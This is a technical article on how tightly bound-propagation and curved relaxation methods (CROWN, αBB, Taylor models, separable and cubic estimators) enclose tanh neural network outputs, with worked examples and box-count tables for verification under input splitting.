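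The lower bound uses the opposite lines. No step needs a solver because a linear combination of linear bounds is still linear, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out.

Take g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2) on [−1, 1]. The first neuron has coefficient 1 and gets its upper line, the tangent at the midpoint, which is 0.762 + 0.420x. The second has coefficient −2 and gets its lower line, the secant, which is 0.684 + 0.222x. Together they give

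U(x) = −0.606 − 0.023x.

Its maximum is −0.583, at x = −1, while the true maximum of g is −0.762. The slopes 0.420 and −0.443 nearly cancel before the calculation uses the box.

U is a function of x, so a verifier can also use it to cut away part of the box. Suppose the property is g(x) ≤ −0.6. The maximum of U is too high to prove it, but U is below −0.6 for all x ≥ −0.24, so only [−1, −0.24] still needs to be checked. A second pass on that interval gives a maximum of −0.72 and completes the proof without a split. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) trims the box in this way with linear constraints on the input, and the smaller box can tighten the bounds of many neurons at once.

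Step 1 takes most of the time. CROWN finds the interval of each hidden neuron by running the same backward pass from that neuron, so its running time grows with the square of the number of layers. A variant, CROWN-IBP, computes these intervals with interval arithmetic and runs only one backward pass, from the output.

### Order two and the prefactor for one hidden layer

Step 3 raises the expression by the absolute value of each coefficient times the gap between that neuron's line and its curve. Step 4 only rearranges terms. At every point x of the box, therefore,

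U(x) − f(x) = Σ |λᵢ| · gapᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over all neurons and λᵢ is the coefficient of aᵢ when the pass reaches it. This is an equation, so the neurons' gaps account for the whole error of the linear bound.

With one hidden layer, λᵢ is the output weight cᵢ. Let ‖Wᵢ‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights from the inputs into neuron i. On a box of width w, the neuron's pre-activation interval is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₁ · w wide. A secant or a well-chosen tangent has a gap of at most M/8 times the square of that width, where M = 0.770 is the largest second derivative of tanh. Adding the gaps gives a prefactor of

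K ≤ (M/8) · Σ |cᵢ| · (‖Wᵢ‖₁)².

The factor M/8 also holds on intervals that contain 0. On these intervals, the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint if that is valid. Otherwise it is the line through the curve's left endpoint that is tangent to the curve farther right, or the secant if no such tangent exists. When the tangent from the left endpoint is used, it meets the curve past the midpoint, so the gap to the right of the tangent point is at most M/2 times the square of half the width. To the left of that point, the line is a chord of the curve, so the gap is at most M/8 times the width squared. DeepPoly's lines have M/2 in place of M/8, so their K can be four times as large.

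For g the formula gives a constant of 0.0962 · (1 · 1² + 2 · ½²) = 0.144, which is 3.6 times the measured range excess of 0.040w² near x = 0. The formula adds the largest gap of each neuron, but these occur at different points, since a secant's gap is largest in the middle of the box and a midpoint tangent's is largest at the ends. Adding the gaps point by point lowers the constant to 0.096. Replacing M by the size of the second derivative of tanh at 1, which is 0.640, lowers it to 0.080. The remaining factor of two arises because a pointwise gap is not the same as a range excess. The lower bound is 0.080w² below g at the centre of the box, but the minimum of g is at the end of the box and is already 0.040w² below the centre value, which leaves an excess of 0.040w².

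| Prefactor for g | K | Boxes, one input | Boxes, five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range excess near x = 0 | 0.040 | 13 | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Largest pointwise gap, any sub-box | 0.096 | 20 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Formula | 0.144 | 25 | 4.6 × 10⁸ |

The counts are for ε = 0.001 and are rounded up to whole boxes along each side, so the first entry for five inputs is 29⁵. The middle row applies to midpoint tangents. Where g is monotone, the tangent is farthest from the curve where g reaches its maximum, and a verifier that also optimises the tangent points can avoid most of that error. The formula is a usable estimate for one input, but for five inputs it gives 22 times as many boxes as the constant at x = 0 does.

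Near x = 0 the computed interval is 0.120w² long, the sum of 0.080w² for the first neuron and 0.040w² for the second. The true range is 0.040w² long, because the two curvatures have opposite signs and partly cancel. Linear bounds preserve cancellation between slopes but not between curvatures. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a relaxation treats a network one operation at a time, its second-order term is a sum of separate maxima, while the exact second-order term is one joint maximum, and no choice of slopes removes the difference.

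Bounds that involve several neurons at once can recover some of this loss, but they take more computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate these bounds only for a few selected neurons. On fully connected image classifiers, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the base version and ran 17% faster.

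### How the prefactor depends on the number of inputs

The network G is the sum of d copies of g, so its prefactor is d times that of g, and its boxes must shrink as d grows. With K = 0.040d and ε = 0.001, a grid on [−1, 1]^d needs about 2√(40d) boxes along each side.

| Inputs d | Boxes along each side | Total boxes | Total if K stayed at 0.040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 324 | 169 |
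| 5 | 29 | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

The count includes a factor d^(d/2), so it grows faster than any fixed base to the power d.

Each neuron of G receives a single input, but a neuron that receives all d inputs can contribute more to K. If each of its d weights has absolute value v, then ‖Wᵢ‖₁ = dv and its contribution to K grows like d². The number of boxes along each side is then proportional to d, so the total number of boxes includes a factor of d^d. If the weight vector instead has a fixed Euclidean length, ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is at most √d times that length, and the contribution grows at most like d.

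A bound on the network's second derivative gives a similar factor. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) expands a smooth network around the centre of the box, using its exact value and gradient there and a bound γ on the size of its second derivative. On a cube of half-width ρ, the error term is γdρ²/2, where the factor d is the number of inputs.

### Depth

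With more layers, two quantities determine what a neuron adds to K: how wide its pre-activation interval is, and how much its output affects the network's output. Let Cᵢ be a constant such that the interval is at most Cᵢ · w wide, and let Λᵢ be an upper bound on |λᵢ|. The equation for U(x) − f(x) then gives

K ≤ (M/8) · Σ Λᵢ · Cᵢ²,

with the sum over every neuron in every hidden layer. Both constants are finite for a fixed network. Interval arithmetic supplies a Cᵢ, and since no line for tanh is steeper than 1, products of the absolute weight matrices supply a Λᵢ. Neither depends on the box, so one K works for all sub-boxes, and the order is two at any depth.

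Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron add up to S and the network has L layers of weights. In hidden layer l, the intervals can be Sˡ · w wide and the coefficients can add up to S^(L−l), so the layer contributes up to S^(L+l) to the sum. For S = 3 and L = 10, the total is K ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸, the same as for McCormick's relaxation. The last hidden layer accounts for two thirds of it, because its intervals are the widest and the formula squares their widths. Tighter intervals therefore help most in the late layers, where they also take the longest to compute.

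Sharifi and Fazlyab's bound on the second derivative has the same structure. For each hidden layer, it multiplies the square of the layer's sensitivity to the inputs by the output's sensitivity to the layer, weighted by the activations' second derivatives. They estimate the first factor with Lipschitz bounds for whole subnetworks, since a product of layer norms is very conservative for deep networks. Even so, their verifier slowed sharply with depth, taking 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds on random tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers at a tolerance of 0.01.

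### Cheap intervals for the hidden neurons

Computing pre-activation intervals with interval arithmetic keeps the order at two, as with McCormick relaxations, because each gap depends on the square of the interval's width. It only raises the constants Cᵢ.

On a small box, a linear bound on zᵢ gives an interval whose width is about w times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives of zᵢ. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute contributions of all paths from the inputs to the neuron, without cancellation, so its interval can be many times wider. In the earlier example tanh(g(x)), interval arithmetic raised the constant by a factor of 3.75, which would multiply the number of boxes in a grid over ten inputs by about 740. Whether a full CROWN pass is worth the time therefore depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of layers.

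Najman and Mitsos give a numerical example of the loss. On [−0.5, 1], the exact range of z³ − eᶻ is [−1.73, −0.73]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2.84, 0.39], and straight lines taken from the relaxing functions give [−2.56, −0.45]. Only the straight-line bounds show that the expression is negative on the whole interval.

Several verifiers use wider intervals to save time. The α-sig method of Chevalier and colleagues computes the intervals of its sigmoid neurons with interval arithmetic. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a compromise called Relaxed-CROWN. Its backward pass stops after a few layers and substitutes linear functions of the input already computed for that layer. The order stays at two because those functions also have second-order gaps. Substituting constant intervals instead would reduce the order to one. In g, for example, substituting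 constants at the hidden layer gives the interval arithmetic bound, which has an excess of 0.42w.

Order two also requires the verifier to recompute the pre-activation intervals after each split. If it splits the input box but keeps the parent's intervals, the lines do not change and the gaps stop shrinking. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) recommends refining the intermediate bounds after each split but warns that the gain is not proportional to the number of bounds updated.

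### Published results on the order

No paper on linear bound propagation appears to state its convergence order for tanh or sigmoid networks, although proving it requires only the neurons' gaps and the backward coefficients. The closest result is for ReLU networks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) proves that the width of CROWN's output interval goes to zero at least linearly as the box shrinks. The proof shows that CROWN's bounds lie within those of a looser interval method, whose output width is at most a constant times the input width. The paper notes that similar arguments work for other activations, but this kind of enclosure can only establish order one. For ReLU, no pair of lines has a better pointwise order, because the gap at the corner is proportional to the width of the interval.

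Ataei writes that no order of accuracy has been established for linear bound propagation in transformers. An attention head multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies the softmax function, so the argument above would also need second-order linear bounds for those operations. Ataei's certificate for a single attention head uses a convex program and provably has second-order error. On the heads of the language model GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in every case, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

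*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) bounds the difference between a network and its tangent plane at a chosen point, so that a controller can plan with the plane and allow for the error. It takes CROWN's linear bounds and corrects for their slopes, which generally differ from the network's gradient. This application needs second-order accuracy, though the paper does not use the term. For a smooth network, the true difference is at most a constant times w², so when w is small a first-order bound would be far larger than the difference, while a second-order bound has the same scale.

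### Before the quadratic regime

The guarantee K · w² describes the gap on small boxes. On a large box, a neuron's pre-activation interval can reach from one flat end of tanh to the other. Halving the box's width may then leave the interval covering most of the curved part and shrink the gap by much less than a factor of four.

Multiplying the input weights of g by 8 shows the effect:

h(x) = tanh(1 + 8x) − 2 tanh(1 + 4x).

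The table gives the range excess on boxes centred at x = 0. The linear bounds use the tangent at the midpoint where it is valid, and otherwise the line through the end of the curve.

| w | Linear bounds | Improvement from halving | Interval arithmetic | Improvement from halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.88 | | 2.00 | |
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.4 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 1.8 | 1.76 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.179 | 3.8 | 0.886 | 2.0 |
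| 0.125 | 0.0429 | 4.2 | 0.426 | 2.1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0104 | 4.1 | 0.211 | 2.0 |

Both methods reach their expected rates at about w = 0.25, where the first neuron's pre-activation interval is 2 wide. The width of that interval matters more than the width of the box, so with larger weights, boxes must be proportionally smaller before quadratic convergence begins. For the sum of five copies of h, a grid of boxes 0.25 wide has 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes.

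On the whole region, linear bounds give a worse lower bound on the output than interval arithmetic. A tangent keeps rising after tanh levels off, so the upper line of the second neuron reaches 2.44 at an input of 5, although tanh never exceeds 1. The linear bounds give the output interval [−3.88, 1.73], and interval arithmetic gives [−3.00, 2.99]. A verifier can compute both and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, which gives [−3.00, 1.73].

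Splitting can make a linear bound worse. On the pre-activation interval [−3, 1], CROWN's upper line for tanh reaches 0.762 at the right end, almost exactly the true maximum. On the right half, [−1, 1], its upper line is steeper and reaches 0.871. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* gives a similar example for ReLU, where shrinking [−3, 2] to [−1, 2] lowers CROWN's lower bound from 0 to −1. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the parent's bound whenever it is tighter. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which relaxes nonlinear feedback systems, notes that relaxations can be very loose on large domains or where the curvature changes. It proves that its refined bound, computed separately on each piece, is never looser than the original.

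In deep networks, the quadratic regime can start at widths smaller than any verifier reaches. For the ten-layer network with S = 3, the second-order guarantee gives no information until w is below about 0.0002, as with McCormick's relaxation. The first-order guarantee starts to help only at about half that width.

### Measurements under input splitting

Published experiments rarely report the error of a bound against box width, so the evidence for the rate is indirect and comes from counts of boxes or branches. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) proposed BaB-input, an early verifier that branches on the network's inputs, partly because each subproblem is then also a box. Later work mostly abandoned input branching for image networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls it inefficient for high-dimensional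 inputs, which is explained by the exponent d in the number of boxes.

Sharifi and Fazlyab give the most useful numbers for networks with few inputs. They ran several bounding methods in the same input-splitting loop on one time step of the double integrator, the two-input control problem used to test ReachLipBnB, at a tolerance of 0.01.

| Bounding method | Branches | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 8.5 | 15.6 |
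| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1 | 3.2 |
| Centre value and Lipschitz constant | 4 | 0.12 |
| Centre value, gradient and curvature bound | 3.5 | 0.04 |

The branch counts are averages over four subproblems. Both versions of CROWN needed only one branch, so the intervals in CROWN-IBP, which take less computation, did not increase the branch count on this task. The running times are a poor measure of the methods' speed. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation per box but was the slowest, so most of its time was probably software overhead.

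The difference between first-order and second-order bounds is clearer in longer runs. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared ReachLipBnB, which uses the centre value and a Lipschitz constant, with their own method, which adds the gradient and curvature. The error of their method is also at most a constant times w², although it does not use linear bound propagation. At a tolerance of 0.01, their method reduced the number of branches from about 1,900 to 600 on the double integrator. On a quadrotor model with six inputs, it reduced the number from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the time from 679 to 386 seconds.

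These reductions, by factors of about three and five, are much smaller than expected from a uniform grid. The count also depends less on the tolerance. With a second-order grid, a tenfold smaller tolerance multiplies the count by 10 for two inputs and by 1,000 for six. In their runs, the count grew by a factor of 3.3 on the double integrator (from 670 to 2,200) and 1.8 on the quadrotor (from 0.93 million to 1.7 million). Most branches evidently come from boxes that are still too large for the order to matter, or from regions that the loop discards early.

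The prefactor also affects the number of branches. On the quadrotor at a tolerance of 0.01, the method needed 1.67 million branches with constants from the product of layer norms and 0.46 million with constants from LipSDP. Solving the semidefinite programs took 7.4 seconds, and the total time fell from 711 to 181 seconds. On the double integrator, LipSDP also gave the fewest branches, but solving its programs took more time than the reduced branching saved.

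Sharifi and Fazlyab's verifier also switches between orders. On each box it computes both the Lipschitz bound and the curvature bound and keeps the better one, at no extra cost because the curvature bound already needs the Lipschitz constant. They prove that the curvature bound is at least as good whenever the half-width of the box is at most

2 · (L − s) / (γd),

where L is the Lipschitz constant for the largest coordinate difference, s is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives at the centre, and γ bounds the second derivative. For g at x = 0, L is 0.25, s is 0 and the neuron-by-neuron bound on γ is 1.15, so the curvature bound is better on boxes up to about 0.87 wide. For h, whose weights are 8 times larger, the limit is 0.11. The limit is largest where the gradient is small, which includes the neighbourhood of the input where the property comes closest to failing, if that input is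 in the interior of the region.

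## Curved bounds: αBB, Taylor models and separable estimators

Straight-line bounds lose the cancellation between the curvatures of different neurons. Bounds built from second or higher derivatives of the network can keep it, as can bounding functions that are neither straight nor convex. On small boxes, these bounds can be far tighter than McCormick's relaxation, but they take more computation per box.

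### αBB: adding parabolas until the function is convex

Chemical engineers developed αBB in the 1990s for functions with two continuous derivatives. On a box with sides [lᵢ, uᵢ], the lower function is

f(x) + Σ αᵢ · (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

The added terms are the parabolas from the earlier proof that convex envelopes have order two, and they are never positive inside the box. Each adds 2αᵢ to the second derivative in direction i, so large enough values of αᵢ make the whole function convex. With one input, α has to be half the size of the most negative second derivative on the box. With several inputs, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives hᵢⱼ) must have no negative eigenvalues after the addition. A common rule that guarantees this is

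αᵢ = max{0, −½ · (hᵢᵢ − Σ |hᵢⱼ| · wⱼ/wᵢ)},

where the sum runs over j ≠ i, hᵢᵢ takes its lowest value on the box, |hᵢⱼ| takes its highest, and wᵢ is the length of side i.

The order follows from the size of the added terms. Each term is lowest in the middle of its side, where it equals −αᵢwᵢ²/4. With d inputs and α the largest of the αᵢ, the lower function is at most (αd/4) · w² below f. Wechsung and colleagues give αd/4 as a conservative prefactor when the verifier computes α once, on the whole region. All the terms reach their minimum at the centre of the box, so the pointwise order is exactly two as long as α stays positive.

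The property needs an upper bound on g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2), so αBB adds a parabola to g, with α equal to half the largest value of g″. Interval arithmetic on the two terms of g″ gives an upper bound of 0.385 over [−1, 1], so α = 0.192 and the prefactor is 0.048. With α fixed at that value, αBB needs 14 boxes for a tolerance of 0.001, about as many as McCormick's relaxation.

When α is recomputed on every box, the upper bound is exact on boxes around x = 0 up to about 0.8 wide. The second derivative of g at 0 is −0.320, and interval arithmetic can prove that g is concave on these boxes, so α is zero. Dividing [−1, 1] into three equal boxes keeps the excess below 0.00001. For the five-input network G, whose Hessian is diagonal, 3⁵ = 243 boxes are enough, compared with 1.8 × 10⁷ for McCormick's relaxation.

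The example is favourable but not unusual. At an interior point where a smooth property comes closest to failing, the function usually curves away in every direction, so αBB needs no correction there.

### Why the observed order can exceed two

Wechsung and colleagues point out that α cannot increase when a box is subdivided, so the prefactor falls during the search. They use this to explain why αBB with recomputed α converged unusually fast in measurements by Bompadre and Mitsos. The order would be above two if α went to zero, but they note that α does not go to zero in general, and cite another of Bompadre and Mitsos's examples as a counterexample.

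With one input, the range excess can be third order even if α stays positive. Suppose f″ changes at a rate of at most L, and α is exactly half the size of the most negative value of f″. The relaxation's second derivative is then between 0 and L · w, so the relaxation is at most L · w³/8 below the chord between its endpoints. Since the relaxation equals f at the endpoints, the computed minimum is at most L · w³/8 too low. Interval arithmetic for f″ adds an error proportional to w, which changes the constant but not the order.

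The lower bound on g shows this. Around x = 0, α tends to 0.160 and the pointwise gap at the centre stays near 0.040w², but the range excess at the lower end is only about 0.019w³.

With several inputs, the rule for αᵢ can spoil the effect. Take

f = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 0.6(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃),

which is convex, since the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 0.4. Each diagonal entry is 1 and the other entries in its row add up to 1.2, so the rule gives α = 0.1 on every cube, however small. On a cube centred at the origin the bound is 0.075w² too low. A verifier that computed the smallest eigenvalue instead would find that no correction is necessary.

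### Second derivatives of a whole network

Applying αBB to a network requires bounds on the network's Hessian. With one hidden layer the Hessian is

Σ cᵢ · tanh″(zᵢ) · wᵢwᵢᵀ,

where wᵢ is the vector of weights into neuron i and cᵢ is its output weight. The cheapest bound ignores the signs and adds up the sizes. For g this gives 0.770 · (1 + 2 · ¼) = 1.155, though |g″| never exceeds 0.41. Half of 1.155 as α gives a prefactor of 0.144, exactly the formula for straight-line bounds in the previous section. A Hessian bound without signs therefore gains nothing over CROWN's lines here. The 243 boxes depend on keeping the signs and on recomputing the bound on each box.

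Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used global curvature bounds for deep networks to certify image classifiers. They allow perturbations within a ball around the image and add one quadratic term that is zero on the ball's surface and negative inside, which is αBB with a ball in place of the box. Because the curvature bounds are global, they do not shrink with the region. The verifier of Sharifi and Fazlyab also uses a fixed curvature bound.

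### Taylor models

A Taylor model of degree q consists of a polynomial p of degree q in the inputs and an interval R that contains f(x) − p(x) for every x in the box. To build one for a network, a verifier starts with the inputs, which are already polynomials, and works forwards. At a weighted sum, it combines the incoming polynomials and intervals using the same weights. At a neuron, it replaces tanh by its Taylor polynomial around the centre of the pre-activation interval and substitutes the incoming polynomial. It then moves all terms of degree above q into R and adds a bound on the error of the replacement.

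For g with q = 2 around x = 0, the first neuron becomes 0.762 + 0.420x − 0.320x². The second, multiplied by −2, becomes −1.523 − 0.420x + 0.160x². Their sum is

p(x) = −0.762 − 0.160x².

The slopes cancel, as they do with linear bounds, and so does half of the first neuron's curvature. Only the remainders, which are proportional to w³, add up without cancelling.

| w | McCormick | αBB, α recomputed | Taylor model, degree 2 |
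|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.192 | 0.361 |
| 1 | 0.0398 | 0.0065 | 0.0174 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.00002 |

The table gives the excess of the upper bound on g for the interval [−w/2, w/2]. On the full region, the Taylor model gives the loosest of the three bounds because the third derivative of tanh reaches −2 at the left end of the first neuron's interval. Its third-order prefactor of 0.045 is valid on every sub-box. At a tolerance of 0.001, this prefactor gives 8 boxes with one input and 13⁵ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁵ with five. The second-order prefactor valid on every sub-box gives 20 and 1.6 × 10⁸.

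In *Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models*, Bompadre, Mitsos and Chachuat (2012) proved that, under mild assumptions, a Taylor model of degree q for a factorable function has convergence order at least q + 1. Simple examples show that the order can be exactly q + 1. They found the same minimum order for McCormick-Taylor models, which bound the remainder with McCormick relaxations instead of intervals. McCormick relaxations improve on plain interval arithmetic by one order, but using them for the remainder does not generally raise the order of a Taylor model. It did give tighter bounds or faster convergence in some of their case studies.

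Even the simplest form of centring can help. Interval arithmetic on the inner function of |z − z² − ¼| makes the final bound first order near z = ½, as an earlier example showed. Bompadre and Mitsos also write the inner function around the midpoint as −(z − ½)². Interval arithmetic on [½ − ε, ½ + ε] then gives [−ε², ε²], and McCormick's bounds on the absolute value are exact.

### How this fits with the ceiling of two

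Bompadre and Mitsos's ceiling applies to the pointwise gap between a convex function below f and a concave function above it. Their argument uses the chord of f, which a concave upper function cannot fall below. A Taylor model's lower function, p plus the lower end of R, can curve downwards wherever f does, so the chord does not limit it.

The ceiling also does not apply to the range excess. αBB is convex and has pointwise order two, but its range excess for one input is third order.

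### The price of a higher degree

A polynomial of degree q in d inputs has (d + q choose q) coefficients, and every neuron has its own polynomial.

| Inputs d | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 462 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 | 53,130 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 96,560,646 |

The second difficulty is bounding the polynomial itself. In the running example, p is a parabola in one variable and its maximum is easy to find. Minimizing a general polynomial over a box is NP-hard, and simple shortcuts can lower the convergence order. For example, around x = −0.5 the polynomial for g is −0.808 + 0.190u − 0.174u², where u is the distance from the centre. On a small box of width w, its maximum is at the right end, where the last term is −0.174 · w²/4. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and uses 0 for the last one, so the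 computed bound is 0.044w² too high and has order two, although the model has order three.

Large boxes cause a third difficulty, because the Taylor series of tanh around 0 converges only for inputs smaller than π/2 in magnitude. At an input of 2, the polynomial of degree 3 is off by 1.6, degree 5 by 2.6 and degree 7 by 4.3, so raising the degree makes the bound worse. Chebyshev models help on wide intervals because they use a polynomial that fits well over the whole interval, but they have as many coefficients as Taylor models.

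*Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of both kinds of model for global optimization: growth in computation, a nonconvex polynomial, and remainder bounds that are too loose on wide domains.

For neural networks, Taylor models are used mainly in control, where a small network reads a few state variables and steers a physical system. The output of one time step feeds into the next, so bounding each step separately with intervals makes the errors accumulate. A polynomial in the initial state tracks how later states depend on it over many steps. *Verisig* uses the equation tanh′ = 1 − tanh², and the similar one for the sigmoid, to turn each neuron into a differential equation, then passes the result to Flow*, a tool that encloses solutions in Taylor models. The later tool POLAR skips the differential equations and carries Taylor models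 through the layers directly, with a polynomial approximation for each activation. A degree-3 model has a manageable 84 coefficients with six state variables, but would have 176,851 with 100 inputs.

### Separable estimators

Zha and colleagues take a different way around the nonconvex polynomial. Their bounding functions are separable, meaning sums of functions of one input each:

u₁(x₁) + … + u_d(x_d).

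The one-input functions may have any number of peaks and valleys. Because the inputs vary independently, the minimum of the sum is the sum of the d separate minima, so the range of the estimator is easy to compute exactly. Zha and colleagues call these bounds superposition relaxations.

The rules for a convex, increasing function φ of a sum show how the construction works. The lower function lets one input at a time move away from its lower end, adds the resulting values of φ, and subtracts the surplus copies of φ at the lower corner. The upper function splits φ between the inputs in proportion to their side lengths. For (x₁ + x₂)² on [0.2, 1]² this gives

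lower: (x₁ + 0.2)² + (x₂ + 0.2)² − 0.16

upper: 2x₁² + 2x₂².

The lower function has the true minimum, 0.16, and the upper function has the true maximum, 4, but the gap between the two functions can be large. At (1, 1), for example, the lower function is 2.72 and the true value is 4.

Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the method splits it into a convex part, max{tanh z, z}, and a concave part, min{tanh z − z, 0}, bounds each and adds the results. The resulting upper bound can be very loose. For tanh(x₁ + x₂) on [−0.5, 1]², the lower bound is exact, but the upper function reaches 1.92 at (1, 1), where the true value is 0.96. The method can cap the estimator at the known maximum of tanh, but the cap introduces a kink, which can destroy second-order convergence, and loosens the upper function elsewhere in the box.

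#### When the order is two

Zha and colleagues prove that composition preserves pointwise order two if the outer function is monotone, convex or concave, and has a Lipschitz continuous derivative. Both parts of tanh qualify, and weighted sums also preserve the order, so the result covers tanh networks of any depth. The order generally falls to one if a computer stores the one-input functions as step functions on a fixed grid, but it stays at two if they are stored as continuous piecewise linear functions built from tangents and secants.

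Dropping convexity does not raise the order here, because a separable function cannot represent an interaction between inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)² on a square of side w, the sum of the values at the lower-left and upper-right corners exceeds the sum at the other two corners by 2w². For any separable function, the two sums are equal. The gaps between (x₁ + x₂)² and a separable lower function at the lower-left and upper-right corners must therefore total at least 2w², so the lower function is at least w² too low at one of them. This limit does not apply to G, because its inputs do not interact. A separable estimator can represent G exactly, except for the error in storing each curve.

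#### Comparison with McCormick relaxations

Zha and colleagues compared separable bounds with McCormick's relaxation on several formulas and one neural network. For Shekel's function, a standard test problem with several sharp peaks, the separable method used as many pieces per one-input function with six inputs as with two, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. On a formula in exponentials, the separable bounds had smaller pointwise gaps throughout, but once the box had shrunk to about 7% of its original width, McCormick's relaxation gave the exact range and the separable bounds did not. On a third formula, whose true values lie between −6.55 and 8.11, both methods were off by between 1,300 and 2,600 on the full region. The error fell quickly as the box shrank, and the separable bounds were consistently tighter.

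The neural network had two inputs and four hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and was trained to imitate the third formula. Because ReLU has a corner, every method was first order on this network. The test therefore cannot confirm the theorem for tanh. On the full region, McCormick's error was more than twice that of the separable bounds. The difference grew as the box shrank, then began to narrow once the box was below about 1% of its original width.

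| Method | Time for the network (µs) |
|---|---|
| McCormick, value at one point | 37 |
| McCormick, value and slopes at one point | 181 |
| Separable, steps on 16 intervals | 1,390 |
| Separable, steps on 128 intervals | 4,030 |
| Separable, piecewise linear | 5,750 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because a tangent plane requires the slopes and bounds the function on the whole box, as the separable estimators do. The piecewise linear version takes 32 times as long. On a first-order problem with d inputs, halving the error reduces the number of boxes in a uniform grid by a factor of 2^d, so the two methods break even at five inputs. On a smooth network the factor is 2^(d/2), and they break even at ten. The actual break-even points would be higher, since the separable bounds take longer to compute with more inputs. Zha and colleagues did not test the bounds inside branch and bound,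 which they name as the next step.

### A cubic underestimator

Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, propose a lower function of order three that takes no convex optimisation. Let c be the centre of the box and L a constant that limits how fast the Hessian changes. The lower function is the second-order Taylor polynomial of f at c, minus

(Θ/6) · ‖x − c‖³, with Θ ≥ L.

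The error of the Taylor polynomial is at most (L/6) · ‖x − c‖³, so the function is valid. The function's gap is at most (L + Θ)/48 times the cube of the box's diagonal, so the gap is third order if Θ = L.

This function is not convex, and minimising it can be hard. Kumar and Bajaj therefore raise Θ until the function is, according to their theorem, concave along each coordinate. Such a function has its minimum at a corner of the box, so the verifier needs only the values at the 2^d corners. Their condition is

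Θ ≥ max{L, 0.6 · a/ω},

where a is the largest diagonal entry of the Hessian at c and ω is the diagonal of the box.

The condition fails when a is positive. The cubic term has zero second derivative at the centre, so the function's second derivative there along the corresponding coordinate is a for every Θ, and the function is not concave along that coordinate. The proof has to show that one quantity is no larger than another, but it replaces the larger one with an upper bound, so the inequality it establishes is too weak.

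For f(x) = x² on [−w/2, w/2], for example, the condition gives Θ = 1.2/w, and both corners have the value 0.225w². The algorithm reports this as a lower bound, but the true minimum is 0.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose the property is g(x) ≤ −0.7618, which fails at x = 0 by about 0.0002. On the box [−0.05, 0.05], the corner values give a lower bound of about +0.00015 for −0.7618 − g(x), so a verifier would wrongly discard the box as safe. The error occurs around interior minima, where the bound matters most, because the diagonal second derivatives there are generally positive.

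The claimed third order is also in doubt. On small boxes the second term in the condition dominates. Because that term contains 1/ω, the guaranteed gap is about a · ω²/80, which is second order. Third order does hold for Θ = L, but the corner rule is then justified only if every diagonal second derivative at the centre is zero or negative.

Kumar and Bajaj tested the method on 130 box-constrained problems with up to 20 inputs, using a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 1,000 iterations.

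| Method | Problems solved | Solved within 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic underestimator | 87% | 81% |
| αBB | 81% | 76% |
| Older edge-concave bound | 73% | 59% |

The older bound subtracts a quadratic term to make the function concave along each coordinate. αBB solved more problems than the cubic bound when the limit on boxes was low. A problem counted as solved when the gap between the best value found and the lower bound fell below the tolerance. A lower bound that is too high closes this gap early, so the 87% may include runs that stopped without a proof. The figures are weak evidence for the method until someone checks the answers against known minima or reruns the tests with a valid rule.

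The computation needed by a repaired version would still grow quickly with the number of inputs d, because a box has 2^d corners (about a million for 20 inputs) and the constant L comes from interval bounds on all d³ third derivatives. L can also be loose. For x₁²x₂ the method gives 3.46, while the true constant is 2.31.

### When a higher order repays its cost

Suppose a second-order and a third-order method have prefactors K₂ and K₃, and both use a uniform grid. The third-order method is faster overall if each of its boxes takes less than

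(K₂/ε)^(d/2) / (K₃/ε)^(d/3)

times as long. For G the prefactors are 0.096d and 0.045d, which gives the following limits.

| Inputs d | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 96 |
| 5 | 13 | 610 | 1.9 × 10⁵ |
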